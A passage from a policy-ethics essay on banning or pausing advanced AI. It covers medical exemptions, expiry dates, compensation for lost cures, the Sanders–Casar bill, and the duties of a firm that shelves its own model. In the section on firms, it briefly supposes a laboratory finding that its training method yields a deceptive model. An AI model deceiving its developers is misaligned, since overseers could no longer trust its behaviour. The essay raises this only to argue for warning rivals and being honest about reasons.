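Narrow scope and exemptions for medical systems matter because people like Joan have the strongest complaint. If exempt systems could deliver half of the expected medical benefit, the ban in the example would cause 3.1 million deaths instead of 6.2 million, and would need to reduce risk only half as much to break even. Officials would need to check that an exempt system was limited to medicine, since one that designs drugs may also design poisons. A military exemption would be much harder to defend. It wouldn't help the patients, and Bostrom thinks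 it could push AI work towards destructive uses and away from public scrutiny.

If a ban has an expiry date, its supporters must justify it again after the evidence has changed. Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, because each time the launch date arrives people may prefer to wait a little longer. But letting a ban expire can also be dangerous, because companies that kept buying chips might then make several years of progress very quickly. A legislature could reduce this danger by limiting the stock of chips during the ban and lifting the restrictions gradually.

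Compensation would answer some complaints better than others. The state can pay Joan for her lost business and help researchers retrain. It can't pay a patient who has died, but it can spend more on saving lives in other ways. At about $5,000 a life, a common estimate for the most effective malaria charities, saving 6.2 million people would cost $31 billion. The cost per life would surely rise long before any government had saved that many, and the people saved wouldn't be the patients who had lost a cure. Still, a government that didn't try would find it harder to claim that it had taken the patients' deaths seriously.

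The Sanders–Casar bill does badly on some of these points. Its list of forbidden traits is broad, its ban on superintelligence has no expiry date, and its pause on other advanced AI has no fixed end date. Its sponsors could make it easier to justify by adding a fixed date for a new vote and a clear exemption for software like Joan's.

### What a firm still owes when it holds back

A firm needs much less justification to shelve its own model. It may stop without proving that the model was dangerous, and even for a poor reason such as boredom, unless it has promised the model to someone or could save people with little sacrifice.

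A developer that stops work because of a danger should usually warn other developers. If a laboratory discovers that its training method produces a deceptive model and says nothing, its rivals may discover the problem only after releasing their own models. A warning takes little effort compared with building a model, so the usual excuse for not rescuing people, that it demands too much, is weak. The developer can leave out details that would help someone reproduce the danger, but it should not leave out details simply to protect its reputation.

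The firm should also be honest about its reasons. If it cites safety when its real reason is cost, legislators may ban similar systems because of a danger that nobody found, and patients could lose access to every other developer's systems too. A hospital that already relies on the firm's system needs enough notice to find a replacement, unless the system is too dangerous to leave running.
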